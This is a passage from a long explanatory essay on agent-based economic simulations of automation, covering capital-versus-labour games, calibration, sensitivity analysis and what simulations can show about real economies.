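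Under the seed-corn rule, agents would also have no lasting reason to prefer either process. Agents in the process with β = 0.1 build up nine times as much capital as labour, and would then earn 5.8 times as much if they all moved to the process with β = 0.9. After moving, they would run their capital down to a ninth of their labour, and would then earn 5.8 times as much if they all moved back.

### How much wear would stop the drift?

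The previous rule affects only the capital that agents commit, but depreciation affects all their capital. As calculated earlier, the process with β = 0.9 does better in the long run than the one with β = 0.1 only if the depreciation rate δ is less than about 0.72 times the fraction s of rewards that agents save.

Realistic values of this ratio are mostly well below 0.72. In Gabriele and colleagues' simulation, households lost 2.5 per cent of their capital per period and saved about 18 per cent of their income. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ratio of 0.14.

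*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* provides a harder test, because its AI hardware wears out quickly. Wossnig assumes that robots lose 5 per cent of their value per year and AI hardware 18 per cent. Households save 15 per cent of their labour income and 65 per cent of their capital income. (They also spend a little of their wealth, which is left out here.) Overall they would save 20 per cent of their income in a process with β = 0.1, and 60 per cent in one with β = 0.9. If a round of the game lasts a year, the ratios δ/s are:

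| | Robots | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Agents still drift towards a high β with robots, but with AI hardware the outcome depends on where they start. Those that start in the process with β = 0.1 save too little to keep up with the wear on their capital, so it settles at 78 per cent of their labour and the labour-intensive process remains the better choice. Those that start in the process with β = 0.9 save three times as much and accumulate enough capital for it to be worth staying there.

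But the paper doesn't specify how long a round lasts. If it lasts a month, AI hardware loses only about 1.6 per cent per round, the ratio at β = 0.1 falls from 0.90 to 0.08, and the drift returns. These changes come from applying the same output formula twelve times a year instead of once, which doesn't make the simulated economy any more realistic.

### Hours or minutes?

Korecki and Carissimo set M to 1 for every process, but how the processes then compare depends on the units of labour. If an agent's 100 units of labour are hours, counting the same labour in minutes gives 6,000 units. With M still at 1, this multiplies output by 60^(1−β), which is about 40 for β = 0.1 but only 1.5 for β = 0.9. The two processes pay the same at the start of the game when labour is in hours, but when it is in minutes, the process with β = 0.1 pays about 26 times as much.

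To avoid this, the modeller can calculate M from data on each process. Suppose a workshop with β = 0.25 uses 200 units of capital and 800 hours of labour to make 400 units of output. Then M is 400 / (200^0.25 × 800^0.75), or about 0.71. If labour is measured in minutes instead, M is about 0.033, and the model still predicts the same output.

In the game without wear, the choice of units directly affects only the first few rounds. Agents in the process with β = 0.1 would own more than 6,000 units of capital after two rounds, and the process with β = 0.9 would then again pay more. But agents often stay with a process that paid well early, so those two rounds could influence which process they end up in.

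Real differences in M would last longer. If M were ten times as large for the process with β = 0.1 as for the other, capital per head would have to reach about 18 times labour per head before the capital-intensive process produced more.

### Where larger models get their numbers

Larger models can have dozens of such numbers, which modellers call parameters. Some are easy to find. Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, calls finding them "direct observation" and gives the net worth of firms and the ages of homeowners as examples. Other parameters describe behaviour, such as how strongly firms react to last year's sales, and statistical offices don't publish these.

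*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) compares eleven macroeconomic agent-based models or families of models, including its own. It finds that most papers take parameters from other studies or set them to reasonable values, and that only four of the eleven were formally calibrated. Another, a model of the Austrian economy, needed no calibration because every parameter came directly from data or from statistical estimates.

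Simulated economies with learning agents have also mostly taken their numbers from existing sources. *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch, 2024) bases the differences between its agents on economic literature and data such as US wage statistics, because data on individual agents weren't publicly available.

Borrowed numbers are easier to judge when the modeller gives a reason for each, as Wossnig does. He sets depreciation for AI hardware at 18 per cent, a compromise between the two or three years before chips become obsolete and the 15 to 30 years that data-centre buildings last. Half of his workers do cognitive work, which roughly matches advanced economies. He gives the owners of the models 25 per cent of AI's value added, a figure he calls "illustrative" and chose with evidence on companies' profit margins in mind.

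When a value can't be observed directly, researchers can run the model with many values and keep those that reproduce real data. Traditionally, they compare a few statistics, which economists call moments. Suppose unemployment in a real economy averages 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. One set of parameters produces an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a second set produces 5.2 and 2.2. The squared errors add up to 1.00 for the first set and 0.53 for the second, so the second fits better. But if the modeller gives the standard deviation three times as much weight, the totals are 1.00 and 1.51, and the first set fits better. Standard methods derive the weights from the data, but Platt considers the choice of statistics arbitrary, and a few statistics can miss important behaviour.

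Bayesian estimation gives a probability for each set of parameters instead of a single best one. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value was before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability that the model would produce those data:

P(parameters | data) ∝ P(data | parameters) · P(parameters)

*Large Population Models* (2025) notes that agent-based models usually have no usable formula for the likelihood, but modellers can approximate it by simulation. Suppose two values of a hiring parameter are equally plausible at first. The model's output comes close to the observed data in 30 of 1,000 runs with the first value and 10 of 1,000 with the second. The first value is then three times as likely as the second, so its probability rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

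Platt compared several of these methods and found that Bayesian estimation consistently did better than methods that minimise a distance. When he applied the most promising methods to a large model of the British housing market, he concluded that they needed further development before they could reliably calibrate models of that size.

The main obstacle was computing time, since a large model may need many thousands of runs. One solution is to replace the model with a surrogate, a machine-learning program that learns from a limited number of runs to predict the model's output. Another is to train a neural network to estimate the parameters from the output. Wiese and colleagues used neural networks for Bayesian estimation of their model for 38 countries. They took tax rates and other observable parameters from data and estimated the rest, mainly those describing how people and firms form expectations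 and make decisions. Of the seven parameters that mattered most to the calibration, five affected how much firms planned to produce and two affected their prices. *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026) applies neural networks to a model more closely related to automation.

### Why different numbers can fit equally well

A good fit doesn't guarantee that the parameters are right. In the capital-or-labour game with wear, capital per head settles at a level that depends on s/δ, the fraction of rewards saved divided by the depreciation rate. Agents who save 20 per cent of their rewards and lose 5 per cent of their capital per round end up with the same capital and output as agents who save 40 per cent and lose 10. With β = 0.5, both groups own four times as much capital as labour. A researcher with data only on capital and output in this settled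 state couldn't tell the two economies apart, however precise the data.

The difference matters if, for example, better machines reduce depreciation by two percentage points in both economies. Output eventually rises by 67 per cent in the first, where depreciation falls from 5 to 3 per cent, but by only 25 per cent in the second, where it falls from 10 to 8 per cent. Data on consumption would have distinguished the two economies, because agents in the first consume 80 per cent of their rewards and those in the second consume 60 per cent.

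Physicists call a combination of parameters "sloppy" if changing it hardly affects the model's output, and "stiff" if a small change has a large effect. Raising s and δ by the same percentage is a sloppy change, while raising one and lowering the other is a stiff one. *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models* (Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues, 2021) finds such combinations in larger models by measuring how the output responds to small percentage changes in every parameter. It covers several standard equilibrium models and Mark-0, a fairly small agent-based model with 14 parameters.

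All the models were sloppy. In Mark-0, the sloppiest combination of parameters has to move about 300 times as far as the stiffest to change the output by a similar amount. Estimating the sloppiest combination as precisely as the stiffest would take about 100,000 times as much data, more than any economy can supply. A later overview of this research, *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (2024), reports that two or three combinations typically account for most of a model's sensitivity.

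Naumann-Woleske and colleagues point out that a model doesn't always need precise parameters, since its predictions may depend only on the stiff combinations. That is reassuring for predictions about an economy that keeps working the same way, but less so for automation, which may change one part of a sloppy combination without changing the other, as the better machines did.

Changing a stiff combination of parameters can also alter the result suddenly. When Mark-0 started from full employment, one step in the stiffest direction produced lasting unemployment, while a step of the same length in the sloppiest direction changed almost nothing.

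*Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) reports biased parameter estimates even in a very simple model of how opinions spread, and warns that the problem could be worse in complex economic models.

### Which numbers matter most?

Researchers use sensitivity analysis to find which parameters most affect a result. The simplest version changes one parameter at a time while holding the others fixed. This shows how the result changes with each parameter, but it misses effects that appear only when several parameters change together.

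As an example, suppose a model produces these unemployment rates:

| | No new products | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Wages don't follow productivity | 16% | 16% |
| Wages follow productivity | 12% | 4% |

New products reduce unemployment from 12 to 4 per cent if wages follow productivity. But a researcher who starts in the top left corner and changes only the products would conclude that new products don't matter.

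Global sensitivity analysis varies all the parameters together. Its best-known measures, Sobol indices, divide the variance of the output among the parameters and their interactions. If the four cases above are equally likely, unemployment averages 12 per cent and has a variance of 24. Averaged over both product cases, unemployment is 16 per cent if wages don't follow productivity and 8 per cent if they do. The variance of those two averages is 16, so the first-order index for wages is 16/24, or 0.67. For new products, the averages are 14 and 10 per cent, their variance is 4 and the index is 0.17. The remaining 4/24, also 0.17, comes from the interaction between the two parameters.

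The total index adds a parameter's interactions to its own effect, which gives 0.83 for wages and 0.33 for new products. In symbols, for output Y and parameter X:

first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

total index = E[Var(Y | all parameters except X)] / Var(Y)

*Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes a parameter's first-order index as the expected reduction in output variance from fixing that parameter. The total index also includes the parameter's interactions with others, so when it is much larger than the first-order index, the parameter matters mainly through those interactions. *Emergent poverty traps and inequality at multiple levels impedes social mobility* (2024) found this pattern in a model of inequality. For two of the model's three summary measures of how the simulated economy develops, every parameter had a first-order index near zero, but the total indices showed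 that the parameters mattered in combination.

Estimating Sobol indices takes many runs. For his analysis of wealth inequality, Wossnig varied eight parameters and ran the model about 1,150 times. The parameter for how much households' investment returns differ had a total index of 0.61, and the one for how long those differences last had an index of 0.24. Economists know little about how people avoid a wealth tax or move their money abroad, so it matters how much those two parameters affect the result. Each had an index of 0.05 or 0.06, but a second analysis of the same size put them nearer 0.13, so the sample was too small to measure their influence precisely.

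The result for government finances is much clearer. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour had a total index of about 1, and every other parameter had an index near zero. The model's conclusions about public debt therefore depend almost entirely on this elasticity, and economists still dispute its value.

When a model is too slow for this many runs, researchers can calculate the indices on a surrogate instead, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes, but any errors in the surrogate carry over to the indices. The indices also depend on the range the researcher allows for each parameter, so a parameter varied by only 1 per cent will usually look unimportant, whatever its real influence.

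### What moved the Keynes+Schumpeter model

*Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) tests one of the best-known agent-based models of a whole economy. In it, some firms invent better machines, others use them to make consumer goods, and demand helps determine output and employment. Consumer-goods firms forecast sales with one of several rules of thumb and can switch to one that has recently predicted better.

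Blando and colleagues varied twelve parameters one at a time, testing six values of each. They had a program repeat each simulation until the average was precise enough. For unemployment, which is usually about 4.7 per cent in this model, that meant a margin of half a percentage point either way. This took an average of between about 1,450 and 14,000 runs, depending on the parameter and the outcome, while exploratory studies often use only 50 or 100.

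Six values make 15 possible pairs. The table shows how many of these pairs had clearly different unemployment at the end of the simulation:

| Parameter | Pairs that differed, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Banks' capital requirement | 15 |
| Tax rate | 15 |
| Inventories that firms aim to hold | 15 |
| Banks' initial mark-up on loans | 13 |
| How strongly firms correct past forecasting errors | 12 |
| How strongly firms follow a weak trend | 10 |
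| Differences in firm size | 6 |
| Memory when comparing forecasting rules | 3 |
| How readily firms switch to a better rule | 0 or 1 |
| How long firms stick with a rule | 0 or 1 |

Higher taxes and stricter capital requirements for banks raised unemployment and reduced growth, but only the capital requirements clearly affected both. Growth was harder to influence than unemployment.

The parameters for switching between forecasting rules barely mattered, although switching is the main novelty of this version of the model. Blando and colleagues suggest that when credit is tight, firms cut production and investment before differences in their forecasts can have much effect. This fits the earlier comparison by Dawid and colleagues, in which four rules for firms' behaviour led to similar economies. But Blando and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect effects the switching parameters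 might have in combination.

The results also apply only near the starting values, which the researchers took from an earlier study instead of calibrating. Some effects are hard to explain. For example, unemployment was lower when banks started with a higher mark-up on loans than when they started with the lowest one. A sensitivity analysis can reveal such an effect, but researchers still have to work out whether it reflects a plausible mechanism or a quirk of the model.

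### Why averaging over settings isn't calibration

Korecki and Carissimo dealt with uncertainty about their agents' learning by averaging over all 1,000 combinations of learning settings.

This prevents them from picking the one combination that gives the most striking result, but it adds no evidence about how people learn. In Bayesian terms, they averaged over the prior without updating it with data. To calibrate the learning settings, they would have to compare the agents' choices with those of real people or firms and give more weight to the settings that match.

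Equal weights are also a choice. The ten learning rates are evenly spaced between 0.01 and 1, so only one is below 0.1. If Korecki and Carissimo had spaced them evenly on a logarithmic scale, which is just as defensible, five would have been below 0.1. Slow learners produced less, so average production would probably have been lower, without any change to the game or any new information about people.

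An average across settings can also be a value that none of the simulations produced. If half the settings lead to a labour ratio of 0.1 and the other half to 0.9, the average is 0.5.

Korecki and Carissimo could calculate Sobol indices from the simulations they have already run, because their single-process runs cover every combination of nine values of β, nine population sizes and the 1,000 learning settings. For the labour ratio, the indices would measure how much of the variation comes from β, learning and population size. For production, they would need to use the logarithm so that a few extreme runs don't dominate.

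## When is a simulation's output evidence about a real economy?

A simulation's output is evidence about a real economy if we have independent reasons to think that its assumptions hold there, or if it has correctly predicted facts that the modellers didn't use to build it. So far, the capital-or-labour game meets neither condition. Such a model can still show that an outcome is possible under certain assumptions, or that a claim about what must happen is false.

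Researchers often publish agent-based models without fully validating them. Arnold (2014), in *What’s wrong with social simulations?*, relies on a survey by Heath, Hill and Ciarallo of 279 articles with agent-based models, published between 1998 and 2008. Heath and colleagues looked for two checks, one comparing the model's mechanism with the real system's and the other comparing its output with real data. In 65 per cent of the articles, the validation was incomplete. A model needs both checks because its output can match the data by luck when the mechanism is wrong, or miss the right numbers because the model is too crude, even if the mechanism is right. Only 44 of the articles gave a reference that would let readers obtain or replicate the model.

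### What Schelling's model establishes

Schelling built his segregation model without data, and philosophers still disagree about what we can learn from it. Suppose 138 households, half of one colour and half of another, live on a grid of 13 by 16 squares, and each is content if at least 45 per cent of its neighbours share its colour. Discontented households move to the nearest empty square where they would be content. When the households are first placed at random, about half of a household's neighbours share its colour. By the end of a typical run, more than three quarters do.

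In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) asks what the result of Schelling's checkerboard model, that mild preferences about neighbours' colour produce sharp segregation, has to do with real cities. Stated with all its conditions (people live on a checkerboard, come in two colours, and so on), the result is a true theorem but not a claim about any city. The interesting claim is that mild preferences tend to cause sharp segregation in real cities. We can't deduce that from the model, so we have to infer it from the model's similarity to the world. We might observe both mild preferences and segregation and conclude that the preferences are the cause. Or we might observe only the preferences and predict segregation, or observe only the segregation and infer the preferences.

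These inferences are safer if the result survives changes to the model. Segregation still appears when households follow other rules for choosing a new home, and when anything from 40 to 90 per cent of the squares are occupied. But Sugden points out that this only makes us more confident about other checkerboard models, not about the real world. He adds that the model's world should be credible, meaning it could exist given what we know about how people behave. He compares it to a realistic novel, whose author can invent the main character's name and home town but can't let him act out of character. Similarly, a modeller shouldn't make agents brilliant in one situation and clueless in another just to get a particular result.

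The philosopher Uskali Mäki instead argues that Schelling's model isolates one cause of segregation by removing others, such as zoning, large income differences and collective action. To apply the result to a city, we would then need to know how the causes combine. Sugden finds it implausible that effects always add up in economics, as forces do in physics. In Dosi and colleagues' automation model, for example, new industries made up for lost jobs only when wages kept pace with productivity, so we couldn't study each cause alone and add the two effects.

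Arnold objects that Sugden offers no way to tell whether an imaginary world is credible without testing it. In *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, Sjölin Wirling asks whether a model that seems credible is even likely to describe something possible.

Arnold still considers Schelling's model useful because researchers can test it by finding out how many neighbours of another group people would accept. A rough answer is enough because the model's result is robust. William Clark and Mark Fossett reported in 2008 that all major ethnic groups have preferences at least as strong as the mild ones Schelling assumed. But Arnold cites research from 2000 which suggests that households react to how they expect a neighbourhood to change rather than to its current mix. That contradicts the model's rule for moving. The model's conclusion may still hold, since Schelling expected forward-looking households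 to make segregation worse, although he didn't simulate them.

Arnold is much more critical of the simulations that followed Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Changes to the rules or payoffs can overturn their results, and biologists usually can't measure the payoffs in nature. In 1987 the biologist Manfred Milinski proposed that pairs of sticklebacks approaching a predator follow the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments. Ten years later he had stopped using the model and treated it as an open question whether the fish cooperate at all.

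The capital-or-labour game falls between these two examples. Almost any agents that respond to pay will produce its labour ratio, and national statistics include the shares of income that go to capital and labour. But the ratio depends on the rule that each agent must either work or invest, and production rises with β only if agents get most of their capital back.

### What an untested model can rule out

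In an earlier paper, *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, Arnold argues that simulations without empirical support prove at best that a phenomenon follows from the modeller's assumptions, not that it can occur in reality.

Such a proof can still be useful if somebody has claimed that the phenomenon is impossible. A single run of Schelling's model refutes the claim that mild preferences always lead to mild segregation. To cast doubt on the weaker claim that they usually do, the model has to give the same result under a wide range of conditions. The people who hold the claim must also accept the assumptions behind the counter-example, because otherwise they can reply that their claim was never about such a world.

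Capital accumulation may make labour scarce and better paid in many real economies, so that more people must go to work, but this is not a general rule. In a single process of the capital-or-labour game, the labour ratio at the indifference point is 1−β however much capital the agents own. The game's rules don't let agents work and invest at the same time, but households in Gabriele and colleagues' economy can do both, and in the version with full depreciation, their optimal amount of work doesn't depend on the amount of capital either.

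A counter-example also limits Korecki and Carissimo's argument that accumulation causes the shift towards capital. Under the seed-corn rule, agents can still save what they earn but have no lasting reason to prefer the capital-intensive process, so the ability to save capital is not enough to cause the shift.

### Does the modeller put the conclusion in at the start?

A simulation, like a proof, shows which assumptions lead to which conclusions. Critics often object that a simulation only returns what its author put into it. This is true of proofs as well, yet people still had to discover that Pythagoras's theorem follows from Euclid's axioms.

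It is harder to tell which assumption produces a result from a simulation than from algebra. The philosophers Aki Lehtinen and Jaakko Kuorikoski argued in 2007 that economists distrust simulations because they can't see the steps between the assumptions and the results. In the capital-or-labour game, the runs show that fewer agents work when β is high, but algebra was needed to identify the sharing rule as the cause.

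When the equations are too hard to solve, researchers can change one assumption at a time and rerun the simulation. *Breaking open the black box of the production function* (Birner, Mazzoli and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2000 paper in which Axtell recommends simulation for this purpose and for finding counter-examples. But the modeller has to vary the assumptions that matter. Korecki and Carissimo varied neither the sharing rule nor the ability to save, so their runs couldn't show whether either caused the result.

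### Can a modeller get any result by choosing how agents behave?

There are far more ways to behave imperfectly than to behave optimally. Economists warn of a "wilderness" of possible behaviour, and usually trace the warning to Christopher Sims in 1980. If a model has ten rules of behaviour and each has three plausible versions, the modeller can build 59,049 different models, and some of them may well produce the result the modeller hoped for.

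Modellers can best answer this objection by choosing rules based on evidence from outside the model, such as experiments on how people learn or records of how firms set prices. The choice may matter less than the number of options suggests, since Dawid and colleagues found that four established sets of rules led to similar economies. Equilibrium modellers face a milder version of the problem, because they still have to decide what people want, what they know and how far ahead they plan. Letting a language model make the agents' decisions doesn't solve the problem, because the results then depend on which language model the researchers use.

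This objection is weak against the labour ratio in a single process, because nobody could have obtained that ratio by picking a convenient learning method. But it is a serious problem for any claim about which of many processes the agents will end up in, because that depends on how they learn.

### Why matching the data can mean little

Many modellers defend a model by showing that it reproduces broad patterns in economic data, such as investment fluctuating more than total output. Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta warned in 2007 that rival models can reproduce the same patterns, so we can't tell from a match which model is right.

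A model's fit to real data supports it only to the extent that rival models fit worse. Suppose that automation and growing market power are equally plausible explanations of a falling labour share, and each has a model. If both models reproduce the fall in 90 per cent of their runs, observing the fall leaves the odds even. If the market-power model reproduces it in only 30 per cent of its runs, the odds become three to one in favour of automation.

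Modellers can respond by testing a model against more patterns. A wrong model that has an even chance of matching any one pattern has about a 3 per cent chance of matching five. But this figure holds only if the patterns are independent and the modeller didn't adjust the model to fit them. Even then, very different parameters may fit the data equally well.

Researchers can also compare the causes behind the patterns in simulated and real data, as well as the patterns themselves. In a method that Mattia Guerini and Alessio Moneta published in 2017, researchers estimate which variables drive which others in each set of data, then count how many of the links agree.

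A falling labour share would be weak evidence for the capital-or-labour game, because offshoring, market power and the automation of tasks can also explain it. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is a better test. The game can explain the fall only if this elasticity is above one for the whole economy, and most estimates are below one, so the game does worse on this test than the other explanations.

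### Would people still behave the same way?

Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economists can't reliably predict the effects of a new policy from behaviour under an old one, because people adapt. The same problem arises with new technology. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' model, for example, relies on job changes from 2010 to 2017. If AI took over most office work, former office workers might make moves that hardly anyone made in those years.

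Learning agents are a partial solution, because they respond to a change in pay without the modeller writing a new rule. But they choose from a fixed list of actions. An agent in the capital-or-labour game can switch to another process but can't join a union, start a new kind of business or vote for a tax on capital.

Equilibrium modellers usually respond to the Lucas critique by building their models on things they don't expect a policy to change, mainly people's preferences and the available technology. This works better for a change in interest rates than for automation, which is itself a change in technology.

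### Can we add up all capital?

Economists have to use prices to add up different kinds of capital, such as tractors and data centres. In 1953 Joan Robinson, an economist at Cambridge in England, asked what unit they use to measure capital in a production function. Her question started a long dispute with economists in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The price of a machine depends on the interest rate, because buyers compare its future earnings with what they could earn by lending the money. It is therefore circular to use the total quantity of capital, measured this way, to explain the return on capital.

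Paul Samuelson, on the American side, conceded in 1966 that we can't always rank production methods by how capital-intensive they are. In his example, there are two ways to make champagne. Method A takes seven units of labour two periods before the sale. Method B takes two units three periods before the sale and six units one period before. If each unit of labour costs 1 and the producer pays interest until the sale, the costs are:

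| Interest rate per period (r) | Method A: 7(1+r)² | Method B: 2(1+r)³ + 6(1+r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 75% | 21.4 | 21.2 |
| 150% | 43.8 | 46.3 |

Method A is cheaper at low interest rates and again at very high ones. In the simple theory, firms move steadily towards more capital-intensive methods as the interest rate falls, so they never return to a method they have abandoned. Studies of real industries have found few cases like this one, but the example proves that "capital-intensive" isn't always a fixed property of a method. In the capital-or-labour game, a method's capital intensity is fixed because each process has its own β.

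Jesus Felipe and John McCombie make a different criticism, which concerns the evidence for the Cobb–Douglas function. In national accounts, output equals wages plus capital income, so Y = wL + rC, where w is the wage and r is now the return on capital. If capital's share of income is constant at β, this equation can be rearranged into

Y = [r^β · w^(1−β) / (β^β · (1−β)^(1−β))] · C^β · L^(1−β)

This is the Cobb–Douglas function, with the bracket in place of the multiplier M. It follows from bookkeeping and a constant share, whatever the technology. So a good fit to the data doesn't show that one per cent more capital would raise output by β per cent. Franklin Fisher had found something similar in 1971 by simulating economies whose firms no single production function could correctly represent. A Cobb–Douglas function still predicted wages well as long as labour's share happened to be roughly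 constant.

Capital is easy to measure in the capital-or-labour game because the agents produce a single good that always sells for 1, so output, capital and money are all the same thing. In a real economy, the value of capital can change without any change in what it can produce. If the price of servers halves, a company's servers are worth half as much but do the same work as before. If capital were measured in money, a Cobb–Douglas process with β = 0.5 would wrongly predict a 29 per cent fall in output.

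Birner and colleagues criticise production functions for leaving out time. In their simulation, orders can take several months, and longer ones are more likely to fail because customers' plans change. In the capital-or-labour game, investors always get their reward in the same round, whether their capital stands for a software licence or a power station.

Economists who use a single measure of capital can defend it as a reasonable approximation when relative prices are fairly stable. Agent-based modellers have a better solution, because they can record which machines each firm owns and don't need to add them up. The Keynes+Schumpeter model does this, but the capital-or-labour game doesn't.

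### Where agent-based models have earned credit

Some agent-based models have passed demanding tests. In 2023, Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published a model of the Austrian economy with millions of agents, using data from national accounts, business records and the census. They compared its forecasts with those of a standard equilibrium model and a statistical model that extrapolates from past data. They describe it as the first agent-based model that can compete with both in forecasting data the modellers hadn't used.

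In a 2025 paper, Cars Hommes, Poledna and colleagues tested CANVAS, a Canadian model, against the same two kinds of competing model. CANVAS is one of the first agent-based models of a whole economy to support a central bank's projections.

According to Axtell and Farmer's review, the main achievements of agent-based modelling are in finance. The models have helped explain why large price changes on stock markets tend to follow other large ones, how trouble at one bank spreads to others, and how housing markets behave.

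Anton Pichler, Farmer and colleagues used a related kind of simulation, in which British industries buy from one another, to accurately forecast the fall in output during the pandemic in the second quarter of 2020. The fall was far outside recent experience.

### Why good forecasts tell us little about automation

A model can forecast well over a few years even if it is wrong about something that matters a great deal for automation. Suppose two models differ only in the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and both start with a labour share of 60 per cent. The table gives the labour share after capital per worker has grown, with the technology unchanged:

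| Growth in capital per worker | Labour share if the elasticity is 0.5 | Labour share if the elasticity is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60.7% | 59.8% |
| Tenfold | 94% | 41% |

If capital per worker grows by 3 per cent over a typical forecasting period of a few years, the two models' predictions of labour's share of income differ by less than one percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. After a tenfold increase, labour receives nearly all income in one model and less than half in the other, but we could not find out which model to trust by comparing their forecasts over a few ordinary years.

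The pandemic forecast is a better precedent because it concerned a large, unfamiliar shock. But Pichler and colleagues knew roughly which industries the lockdown would close and who could work from home, and had to work out how the damage would spread through an economy whose production methods stayed mostly the same. With automation, we don't know in advance which work machines will take over or how quickly, and production methods will also change.

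### Does capital need ever fewer labourers?

The claim that capital needs ever fewer labourers goes further than Korecki and Carissimo's results, but it is a natural way to read them. It depends on several premises:

| Premise | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller share of agents works in a process with a higher β | Shown for the game | The sharing rule sets the labour ratio at 1−β |
| When capital is plentiful, the process with the highest β pays best | Shown under certain conditions | Agents must get most of their capital back, wear must be slow and prices must stay fixed |
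| Agents learn to move to that process | Untested | The published results don't include a random-choice baseline |
| People either work or invest | Assumed | Many people with savings also work |
| An agent who stops working stands for a worker who loses a job to a machine | Assumed | No machine in the game does a labourer's work |
| Processes with an ever higher β become available | Assumed | The game's values of β stop at 0.9 |
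| Capital accumulation has the same effect in a real economy | Untested | Korecki and Carissimo don't compare the game with data |

Even within the game, the share of agents who work can keep falling only if someone introduces new technology, and the game has no rule for inventing it, so the word "ever" is wrong. At the indifference point of a process with β = 0.9, one agent in ten works, however much capital there is. For that share to fall to one in a hundred, someone would have to introduce a process with β = 0.99.

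The claim is true in the game if it means only that each unit of output needs less labour as capital accumulates, but that can happen while everyone keeps working.

Researchers could replace some of the assumptions with evidence. For example, lottery winners receive capital by chance, so researchers can use their behaviour to test whether people stop working when they own more capital. David Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish winners reduced their earnings only modestly, whereas the game's rules impose an all-or-nothing choice between working and investing.
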